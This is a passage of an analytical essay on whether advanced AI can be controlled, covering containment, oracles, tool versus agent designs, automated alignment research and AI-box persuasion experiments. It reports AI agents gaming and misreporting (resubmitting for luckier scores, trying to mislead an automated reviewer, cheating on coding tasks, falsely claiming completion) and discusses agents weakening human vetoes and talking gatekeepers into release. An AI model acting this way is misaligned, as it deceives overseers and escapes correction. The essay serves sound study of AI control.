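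The risk could rise if the capability gap widens, the number of systems grows, or overseers become careless after some years without an incident. Self-modification could increase it the most, because every new version is another opportunity for something to go wrong. If a system modified itself once a day, with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake each time, the chance of at least one such mistake would reach 63% in a hundred days. With a 1% chance per year, that would take a hundred years.

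The risk could fall if early failures were small enough for people to survive and learn from, or if a system that people had good reason to trust could check its successors. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, notes that an AI faces its own control problem when it switches on a more powerful AI. Even a selfish system would then have some reason to be careful about what it builds, though its precautions might not protect us.

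Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with the danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Koçak and colleagues compared his argument with Yampolskiy's and found that both men treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irreversible mistakes. The first question largely determines whether *h*ₜ falls. The other two concern whether people would survive a failure and learn from it.

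### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that the risk will rise. In his view, people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The firm with the coding agent can do most of this today, though it cannot fully understand the agent. Aguirre holds that it is essentially impossible to meet all five conditions with a superintelligence, and he gives three arguments.

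One is that control sets people against an adversary that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He thinks people would lose no matter what constraints they started with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains how this conflict could arise without any malice. Anyone who can stop an agent or change its goal makes that goal less likely to be met, so for a great many goals the agent does better if that person's veto is weaker. The agent could weaken the veto without hurting anyone, by arranging matters so that it is never used. *The Veto Variable* therefore argues that even a goal of protecting human welfare would leave part of the problem in place, because an agent with that goal has no reason to remove people but may still have reason to manage them.

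According to *The Veto Variable*, this reasoning holds only if the agent regards its goal as settled and sees an override as worthless, both as evidence about the goal and as a correction of its own mistakes. An agent that took an override as a sign that it had probably made a mistake would have a reason to keep the veto. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building such an agent, one that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from what they do. But as the agent learns more, it learns less from each correction, and the incentive to remove the veto may return.

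*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the puzzle of a system that accepts constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it has the right values, somebody must already have solved alignment. It might also accept them because it operates among other agents and benefits from their trust, but this is not a very secure basis for control. Rome gave its dictators emergency powers on similar terms, and such powers have tended to expand when the checks on them weakened.

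Aguirre's next argument assumes that alignment has succeeded perfectly. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her company. She lives through about a week in each company year, and while she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through ten forty-hour working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) and describes well-meaning staff finding ways to route decisions around her because they cannot wait. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a chief executive can control employees who disagree with her about all sorts of things. In his analogy, the executive loses control even though all her employees are on her side.

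The slow executive loses control because she tries to run the company by making decisions as they come up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can keep effective control without approving every action, because bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can take over much of the work. A board of directors that meets four times a year controls a company in this way. The executive could rule in advance that nobody may sell a factory or borrow more than a certain sum without her signature. Her slowness would not weaken this rule, because the sale or loan could not go ahead until she signed. A clever enough company might still get what it wanted without breaking the rule, depending on how well she chose it.

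However, if she takes one day to think about a loan before signing, the company waits for fifty days, and a competitor with a less careful executive gets the business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to provide essential services afterwards.

Aguirre's remaining argument is about this kind of pressure. Companies and countries race one another and gain by delegating more and more to AI, and systems may spread beyond their builders' reach, so even controls that would work may never be put in place. I think this is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it concerns what people will do under present incentives, and people have sometimes changed incentives.

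Aguirre seems to accept as much. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), called superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable". *Control Inversion* uses similar language in places, but it also grants that a technical path to a controlled superintelligence might exist, through formally verified systems whose abilities developers expand gradually and with extreme care. He thinks following this path would require reversing nearly all current priorities. *Control Inversion* is therefore a forecast of what will happen if those priorities continue, and research on verification would be part of changing them.

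### What machines need from their surroundings

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that general AI would eventually destroy the conditions for human life, even if nobody raced to build it and even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone.

Suppose that AI becomes self-sufficient, so that machines mine the materials, run the factories and replace their own parts without human help. Making their silicon chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and the oxygen and moisture that people need corrode metal. The parts also vary slightly, and so do their effects on the world. Effects that help the parts last and multiply would become more common, as useful traits do in natural selection. Over a long period, the environment would therefore become better suited to machines and less suited to people.

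The obvious objection is that a well-meaning superintelligence would notice the shift and correct it. One reply, from the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen's post on whether the problem is solvable, is that correction needs feedback: the system has to detect its effects on the world, compare them with what is safe, and intervene. But its hardware is finite, and it interacts with a far more complex world in more ways than it could measure or model, so some effects will always escape it, and selection works on those.

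Control seldom requires a system to track all its effects, which surely no system can do. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the air. To keep people alive, a superintelligence would have to monitor a fairly short list of things, such as the temperature, the composition of the air, and the supply of food and water, and act before any of them changed too much. Landry and Ellen would have to show that harmful changes either escape notice until it is too late or build up faster than anyone can reverse them. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that some effects go unmeasured.

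Selection also needs variations that survive copying. The discussion of *The Control Problem* raises the question of whether error correction could counteract selection for harmful behaviour. A computer can compare a copied program with the original bit by bit and discard any copy that differs, which no animal can do with its genes. This would greatly slow evolution in the software. It would help less with worn machinery or leaking chemicals, because there is no perfect original to compare them with.

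One critic suggested that the machines could leave Earth for somewhere that suited them better. The reply was that an invasive species in Australia could also leave. This is a good reply because even if some machines left, we would not be protected from the ones that stayed.

The argument mainly lacks numbers, such as how long the drift would take. People and friendly machines would have a long time to deal with it if it took ten thousand years, but they might not if it took twenty. The argument still gives a reason to keep AI dependent on human maintenance, because the process Landry and Ellen describe begins only when machines can do without us.

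### Contradictions, bets and missing methods

A few of these claims are strict contradictions, such as the order "Disobey!" and the perfect harm checker of Alfonseca and colleagues. There is no contradiction in people controlling a superintelligence, because employers control people more intelligent than themselves. A writer quoted by Yampolskiy puts the contradiction into the definition, describing superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". Nobody can control an intelligence defined that way, but it does not follow from the definition that anyone can build one.

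Most of the other arguments depend on predictions about the world. Yampolskiy predicts that the yearly risk will not fall fast enough, Aguirre that speed and competition will defeat any rules, and Landry and Ellen that selection will outpace correction. Some of these predictions look like proofs, such as a "theorem" Yampolskiy reproduces, which says the global control problem has no solution because somebody could take a provably safe AI, remove its safety features and distribute it so widely that nobody could recall it. Somebody might do this, but it depends on who has access to the program and who is trying to stop them. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk on the podcast. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and 26% forecasts, compared with 19% for present facts and 11% for values. Language models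 sorted the disagreements, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, so the exact figures matter less than their order.

The remaining argument is that no one knows how to control advanced AI. Yudkowsky says that by "impossible" he has only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that," not a mathematical proof from stated axioms. How much this should worry us depends on how hard people have looked, and in 2022 Yampolskiy could not find any academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable. For Yudkowsky, at least, the obstacle is a shortage of time and of second chances. He has said that if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about their solving it eventually.

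## Can a system limited enough to control still do work that matters?

People could gain some of that time by building only AI systems limited enough to control, as long as those systems did enough useful work that nobody insisted on stronger ones. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and considered two ways of making it safe. He dismissed the first, physical confinement, because he thought a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more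 dangerous kind.

Built-in rules are a form of alignment rather than containment, but the same objection applies to containment, because a sealed machine is also less useful than one with free access to the network.

### What a restriction costs

Vinge offers no evidence that safe rules must reduce ability, and some restrictions don't reduce it at all. The firm's coding agent repairs failing tests just as well without the password to the customer database. A restriction makes a system less useful only when it blocks something people want done, which often happens because nobody can write a rule that blocks only the harmful actions. Pérez-Acle's better program checkers rejected far fewer safe programs than the crudest one. The loss of usefulness therefore depends partly on how good the methods are, and research can improve them.

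The cost of safety is the performance or money lost for a given reduction in risk. Suppose the unrestricted coding agent does £1 million worth of work a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a leak that does £30 million of damage. On a sealed machine it does £800,000 worth of work, and the chance of a leak falls to 0.1%. The cost of safety is then £200,000 a year, but expected damage falls by £570,000, so sealing the machine is worth it. If customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, however, the firm itself saves only £57,000 and has a financial reason to leave the agent unrestricted. A rival that leaves its own agent unrestricted can also charge less.

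Two different trade-offs are at work here:

| | Technical trade-off | Competitive trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | The restricted system does the job worse or more slowly | The careful developer loses business or power to a careless one |
| If everyone adopted the restriction | The loss would remain | The loss would mostly disappear |
| What reduces it | Better methods | Shared rules, liability for damage, or a smaller technical loss |

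Vinge's prediction depends on restrictions making a system less useful and on competition pushing developers to drop them. A rival gains by dropping a restriction only if the restriction makes its system less useful, so research that reduces this loss also weakens the competitive pressure.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that even a foolproof method of control would need worldwide enforcement, because governments and companies could gain an advantage by loosening it. Vinge made the stronger claim that a law against such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. As a counterexample, Eden cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic engineering experiments. Eden says everyone observed it. But the scientists probably gave up much less than a company would by holding back its best product,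 and the conference recommended that the research continue under safety guidelines.

### Machines that only answer questions

One design meant to escape the trade-off is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

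An oracle can answer questions but cannot act, so the firm's engineer would have to describe the failing tests, read the answer and make the changes herself. The answers can still be dangerous, because they affect the world as soon as somebody follows them. If the oracle has a goal, such as being right as often as possible, it might steer people towards easy questions or influence events to make them more predictable. An owner could also misuse a perfectly obedient oracle.

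Designers can restrict an oracle further. A low-bandwidth oracle can send only a little information, such as a choice from a thousand options (about 10 bits). A counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, so it gains nothing by influencing the reader. To train one, designers can hide some of its answers at random and have a computer compare them with what later happens.

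These restrictions narrow the range of useful questions. Ten bits are enough to pick a drug from a list but not to describe a new one. A counterfactual oracle can learn to predict next month's wheat price, because the price will appear whether or not anyone reads the prediction. It can't learn to invent treatments this way, because nobody would try a treatment described only in a hidden answer. An oracle keeps most of its value on questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them.

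### Tools that people turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute, now called MIRI, had neglected a safer kind of AI. His model for this was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the choice to the driver.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given their data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with the alternatives and their likely results. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave execution out. Unlike an oracle locked in a box, a tool has no goal that deceiving its user would serve. If it needs more data, it reports what to collect and why.

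The user of a tool gives up speed and convenience, and still depends on what the tool shows her. A summary may leave out a drawback that would have mattered to her, and she is likely to check less carefully as she comes to trust the tool. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a tool asked for the best plan must consider every resource its user has, including the tool itself. The best plan may be to let the tool carry out the work. If so, the user can refuse only by knowingly accepting a worse plan.

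Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* centres on this pressure. One of its arguments, an economic one, is that if a person's checking takes up a share *h* of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. If checking takes half the time, for example, the process can become at most twice as fast. That limit would be crippling in high-frequency trading, where profits depend on tiny fractions of a second. Checking matters much less in drug development, where a week of review by chemists hardly delays years of clinical trials.

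Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also do everything a tool can by only communicating, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Many of his examples are choices inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a sealed system can make those choices too. It can't experiment on the outside world, which matters a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others.

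Karnofsky answered people who expected a race to build agents by arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release one for the sake of power would not use a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy is security against such people. Security works against a reckless few, but AI companies are building agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page also argues that training AIs to be more effective makes them behave more like agents, whatever the engineers intended.

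Today's language models fit Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents only in part. The model has no separate execution step that can be removed, but the software around it determines whether its suggestions appear on a screen or run as commands. The same model can therefore be a tool in one product and an agent in another. Tool mode is still easy to provide, but a customer who wants an agent needs only different software.

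### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues revived the idea of AI without agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it or trying to please people. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so when the evidence supports several theories, the answer would reflect all of them.

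The Scientist AI is designed not to carry out tasks, but Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of the lost usefulness. An ordinary agent would do the work, and the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm. Software would then block any action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The theorem about perfect harm checkers does not rule this out, because the system only has to estimate risk.

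The Scientist AI would still have to estimate very small risks accurately. If an agent took a million actions a day, each with a risk just below a limit of one in a million, it would cause harm about once a day on average. Somebody could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting the answers to software that carried them out, so its owners would have to control who used it and how. Developers would still have to show that such a system could keep up with agents on the work customers pay for.

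### Where usefulness and control overlap

A given piece of work requires some minimum ability, and people can control a system only up to some maximum ability. If the minimum is lower than the maximum, a system with ability between the two can do the work and still be controlled. If the minimum is higher, people must give up either the work or control.

Each kind of work has its own *u*. Planning a route takes far less ability than running a company. *c* also varies, because a system with little access may need much more ability to do harm than one with broad access. Vinge's claim is plausible for some combinations of work and access and plainly false for others. The most important case for a funder is safety research, because if controllable systems can do it, they may raise *c* for later systems.

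In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on a modest scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods that would correct ten faults in smaller models. Four concern truthfulness: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination (making claims that a given source does not support) and concealing uncertainty. Two involve hostile input: jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The remaining four are power seeking, social bias, violation of privacy and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

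For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a method in a short paper before seeing any results. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The agents knew the tests' names but never saw the questions, and they did not know about a further test. The rules also barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

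A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original result and a perfect one. Raising a result from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They rejected any method that measurably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

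The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. On all ten faults, the leading method also improved hidden-test results. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general ability intact.

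The contest was very uneven because the agents could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average for human proposals. The agents beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

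In another experiment, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to each researcher. But all the runs drew on people's published research, and on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one known technique. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can refine existing ideas cheaply than that they can replace the people who think of them.

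The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. This is a small example of practical containment, in which agents that sometimes cheated still did useful work. But it was an easy case, because Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and their misconduct tended to appear in their written reasoning.

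Tests already existed for all ten faults. The study appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title is more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and a method may have damaged abilities they did not measure.

### Using weaker systems to make stronger ones safe

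Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a tool might help people solve the safety problems of agents. Several developers and researchers now hope to go further and have each generation of AI help to align the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out a version of the plan:

1. People build an agent that can do alignment research and satisfy themselves that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
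2. The agent and its human colleagues study how to align a slightly more capable successor, and estimate the chance that the successor has a hidden goal.
3. If that chance is low enough, the successor joins the research on the generation after it.
4. People hand over more of the work each time, and eventually most of it.

The hope is that a small capability gap at each step keeps the next problem solvable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the same two problems the plan addresses: how alignment can keep up with fast-improving models, and what to do once models are smarter than people. That work came from an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, where agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

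Chen and colleagues tried one step of the plan. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability (156 and 158 on a general index), and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its results on the same kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate its success.

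Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever sabotages it. Much alignment research consists of judgments that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as what good behaviour in tests implies about behaviour in the world. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Current models already make many noticeable errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

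Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is about 10%. Agents trained the same way are likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here a mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system is released. The risk of a mistake also builds up over successive handovers.

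A more basic objection is that any system able to solve alignment for a superintelligence would already be dangerous. It would need to understand how AI systems deceive people, how training changes their goals and where human reviewers go wrong, which is also what a system would need to know to mislead its reviewers. Gwern makes a similar point about tools in reply to Bostrom, who had warned that dangerously creative plans appear once a system is capable enough. Gwern argues that people can't have a tool that capable without the creativity.

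The objection is strong if one system has to do the whole job, but people can divide the work, and knowledge is less dangerous in a system with little access to the world. The August study puts at least one kind of safety research, the search for training methods that improve results on existing tests, within reach of systems that people can supervise. It does not show the same for the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. People could make those judgments themselves, but the research would then face Gwern's limit on speed. If human judgment takes a tenth of the time now spent on alignment research, handing over everything else makes the research at most ten times faster.

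A tenfold gain would be large, but the agents working on alignment would be competing with agents working on capability, where results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each trial took about half an hour. They expect that harder faults may show up only when an agent works for days, so each trial would take much longer and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Controllable systems would then have to finish the alignment research before competition led developers to build systems that people could not control.

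## How far can a very intelligent system get if its access is restricted?

People disagree about how much more capable a system they could control by restricting its access. If a sealed machine can contain a system far more capable than its developers, the developers could use such systems for difficult work before anyone has solved alignment. Restricting access achieves very little if a highly intelligent system can get around every barrier.

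### Why a barrier might not hold

Bostrom doubts that barriers would hold, partly because a superintelligence might infer what people withhold from it, perhaps by reasoning alone. It would also have reason to perfect powerful technologies, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule, because these would help with almost any goal.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, says that a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into complying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that merely letting such a system send emails would give it vast power, because it would know exactly what to write to make people do what it wanted.

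However, even a very intelligent system cannot work out everything by reasoning alone. Suppose the firm protects its customer database with a random password of twenty letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, and nothing the coding agent can observe on its sealed machine helps to narrow them down. It would have to get the password from a person or get into the database through a software flaw. The case against barriers therefore depends mostly on how easily an AI could get people to give it access and how many software flaws it could exploit.

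### Persuading the gatekeeper

The best-known evidence about people comes from a game Yudkowsky played to answer the frequent suggestion that developers could simply isolate an AI inside a computer. His standard reply, he recalls in *Shut up and do the impossible* (2008), was that "Humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would persuade somebody to let it out. To make the point, he played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who thought they could keep it in. The volunteer, as gatekeeper, only had to keep refusing for two hours.

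Yudkowsky won the first two games. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He played three more games, won one, lost two, and stopped playing.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes the volunteers were a random sample of gatekeepers, which they were not. The rules keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why some gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper who believed that lives depended on the answer might have been firmer, but a real gatekeeper might face a far more persuasive opponent, and for years. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game, not registered beforehand, in which the gatekeeper gave in to someone they lived with. These games show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a firm decision, but they give little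 idea how often.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to win them over, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

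The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, but that improvement could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

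The most useful result for containment is that the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true. Limiting speed and length removed the AI's advantage, which is encouraging for designs such as the low-bandwidth oracle, but a system that chose its words better might keep its advantage under the same limits.

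Changing a stranger's opinion on policy is presumably much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a password. The participants had no duty to resist, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. The AI's influence on their opinions also mostly wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading matters little for containment, though, because a gatekeeper only has to give way once.

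The firm can require more than one engineer to approve access, so that persuading one is not enough. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of talking any one engineer into granting access, and makes fifty attempts. If a single engineer can grant it, the agent almost certainly succeeds. If two engineers must agree and each decides independently, the chance is 1% per attempt and about 40% over all fifty. Requiring a third brings the overall chance below 5%. These figures would be lower if engineers reported the attempts, and higher if they influenced one another.

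### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that intelligence alone does not bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Similarly, an AI system can become more capable without becoming more powerful if it doesn't also get the means to act. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit those means with familiar methods such as auditing, fail-safes and least privilege (giving a system only the permissions its task requires). They think people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs.

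Stalin's ability to achieve his goals is more naturally explained by his command of a state than by his intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) observes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

*AI is not normal technology* calls the picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the premise that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It also disputes their forecast that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment is weak evidence against that forecast, because participants gave away their own money, but they could give at most a pound and the cause was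 a good one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, and containment depends on that difference. But a capable system may soon be given power. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the bottlenecks between capability and its effects will take decades to work through. That may be true of the whole economy, but a single firm can give its agent the password to the customer database in a few seconds.

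### Three routes to an effect

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the distinction a more exact form. Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, scores an agent from 0 to 1 on its intelligence (*I*), its relevant knowledge (*K*) and the actions open to it (*C*). He writes its impact as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

The first term is what the agent achieves by discovering something new. The second is what it achieves by following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third is what it achieves merely because it can act, as a ruler of ordinary ability can after inheriting a police state. Luuk calls *C* "control", meaning the agent's access rather than people's control over the agent.

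Suppose the coding agent scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.1 for access. Its impact is 0.045 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.195. Cutting its intelligence to 0.1 lowers the total by about a fifth, to 0.155. Halving its access halves the total, because access (*C*) appears in every term. The last term, which is access alone, also fits a warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that quite limited systems can be hard to control if they operate on a large scale or are connected to consequential decisions.

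The formula cannot settle the dispute with Bostrom, because Luuk built it so that an agent without access has practically no impact. He describes it as an accounting device, not a measured law. Bostrom worries that a very intelligent agent would increase its own access, and the formula has no term for that.

Luuk addresses this possibility separately and lists six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

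1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either knows enough to cause a catastrophe already, or still lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into enough access to cause the catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and access together make it able to do so.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

Containment is mainly meant to prevent the fourth condition, and alignment the sixth. How much each condition matters depends on the danger. If a single login already controls a machine that could kill millions, the agent only needs access. If it has to develop a new weapon first, the time that research takes may be the main obstacle. Blocking the fast route doesn't rule out a catastrophe that takes years or happens by accident, though a slower one would give people more time to respond.

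### The experimental bottleneck

Luuk thinks a superintelligence would acquire knowledge slowly wherever it needed physical experiments. He argues that Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without the centuries of mathematics and observation that came after him. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Even a brilliant idea for a drug needs days or weeks of synthesis, weeks or months of toxicity tests, and years of clinical trials.

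To work out how much time intelligence can save, Luuk imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. A fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. With probability *b*, which represents intelligence, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

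*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

Luuk sets *b* at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent's chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the ordinary agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, a 4.8-fold advantage. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed ninefold (0.9 / 0.1).

Neither agent can make a test run faster. On average, the superintelligent agent needs 1.1 tests to find a productive hypothesis and the ordinary agent needs 5.3. If a test takes a minute, both finish in under six minutes. If it takes six months, the superintelligent agent still waits nearly seven months, and the ordinary agent waits more than two and a half years.

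The ceiling of 9 is less informative than it seems, because it is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose. When he compared the superintelligent agent with a weaker one, whose *b* was 0.009, the advantage in his simulations reached 55. Since *b* cannot exceed 1, no agent could beat his ordinary agent by more than ten to one. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans". It is unclear how anyone would measure that, but it would fit on Luuk's scale only if people scored 0.001 or less.

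### What authorisation steps do

The simulations cover whole research programmes, in which some discoveries make others possible and each agent continues until it can make no more progress. A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. In some runs, ten important steps also need authorisation, which makes them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time over 100 runs, where one unit is the time a digital test takes.

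| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

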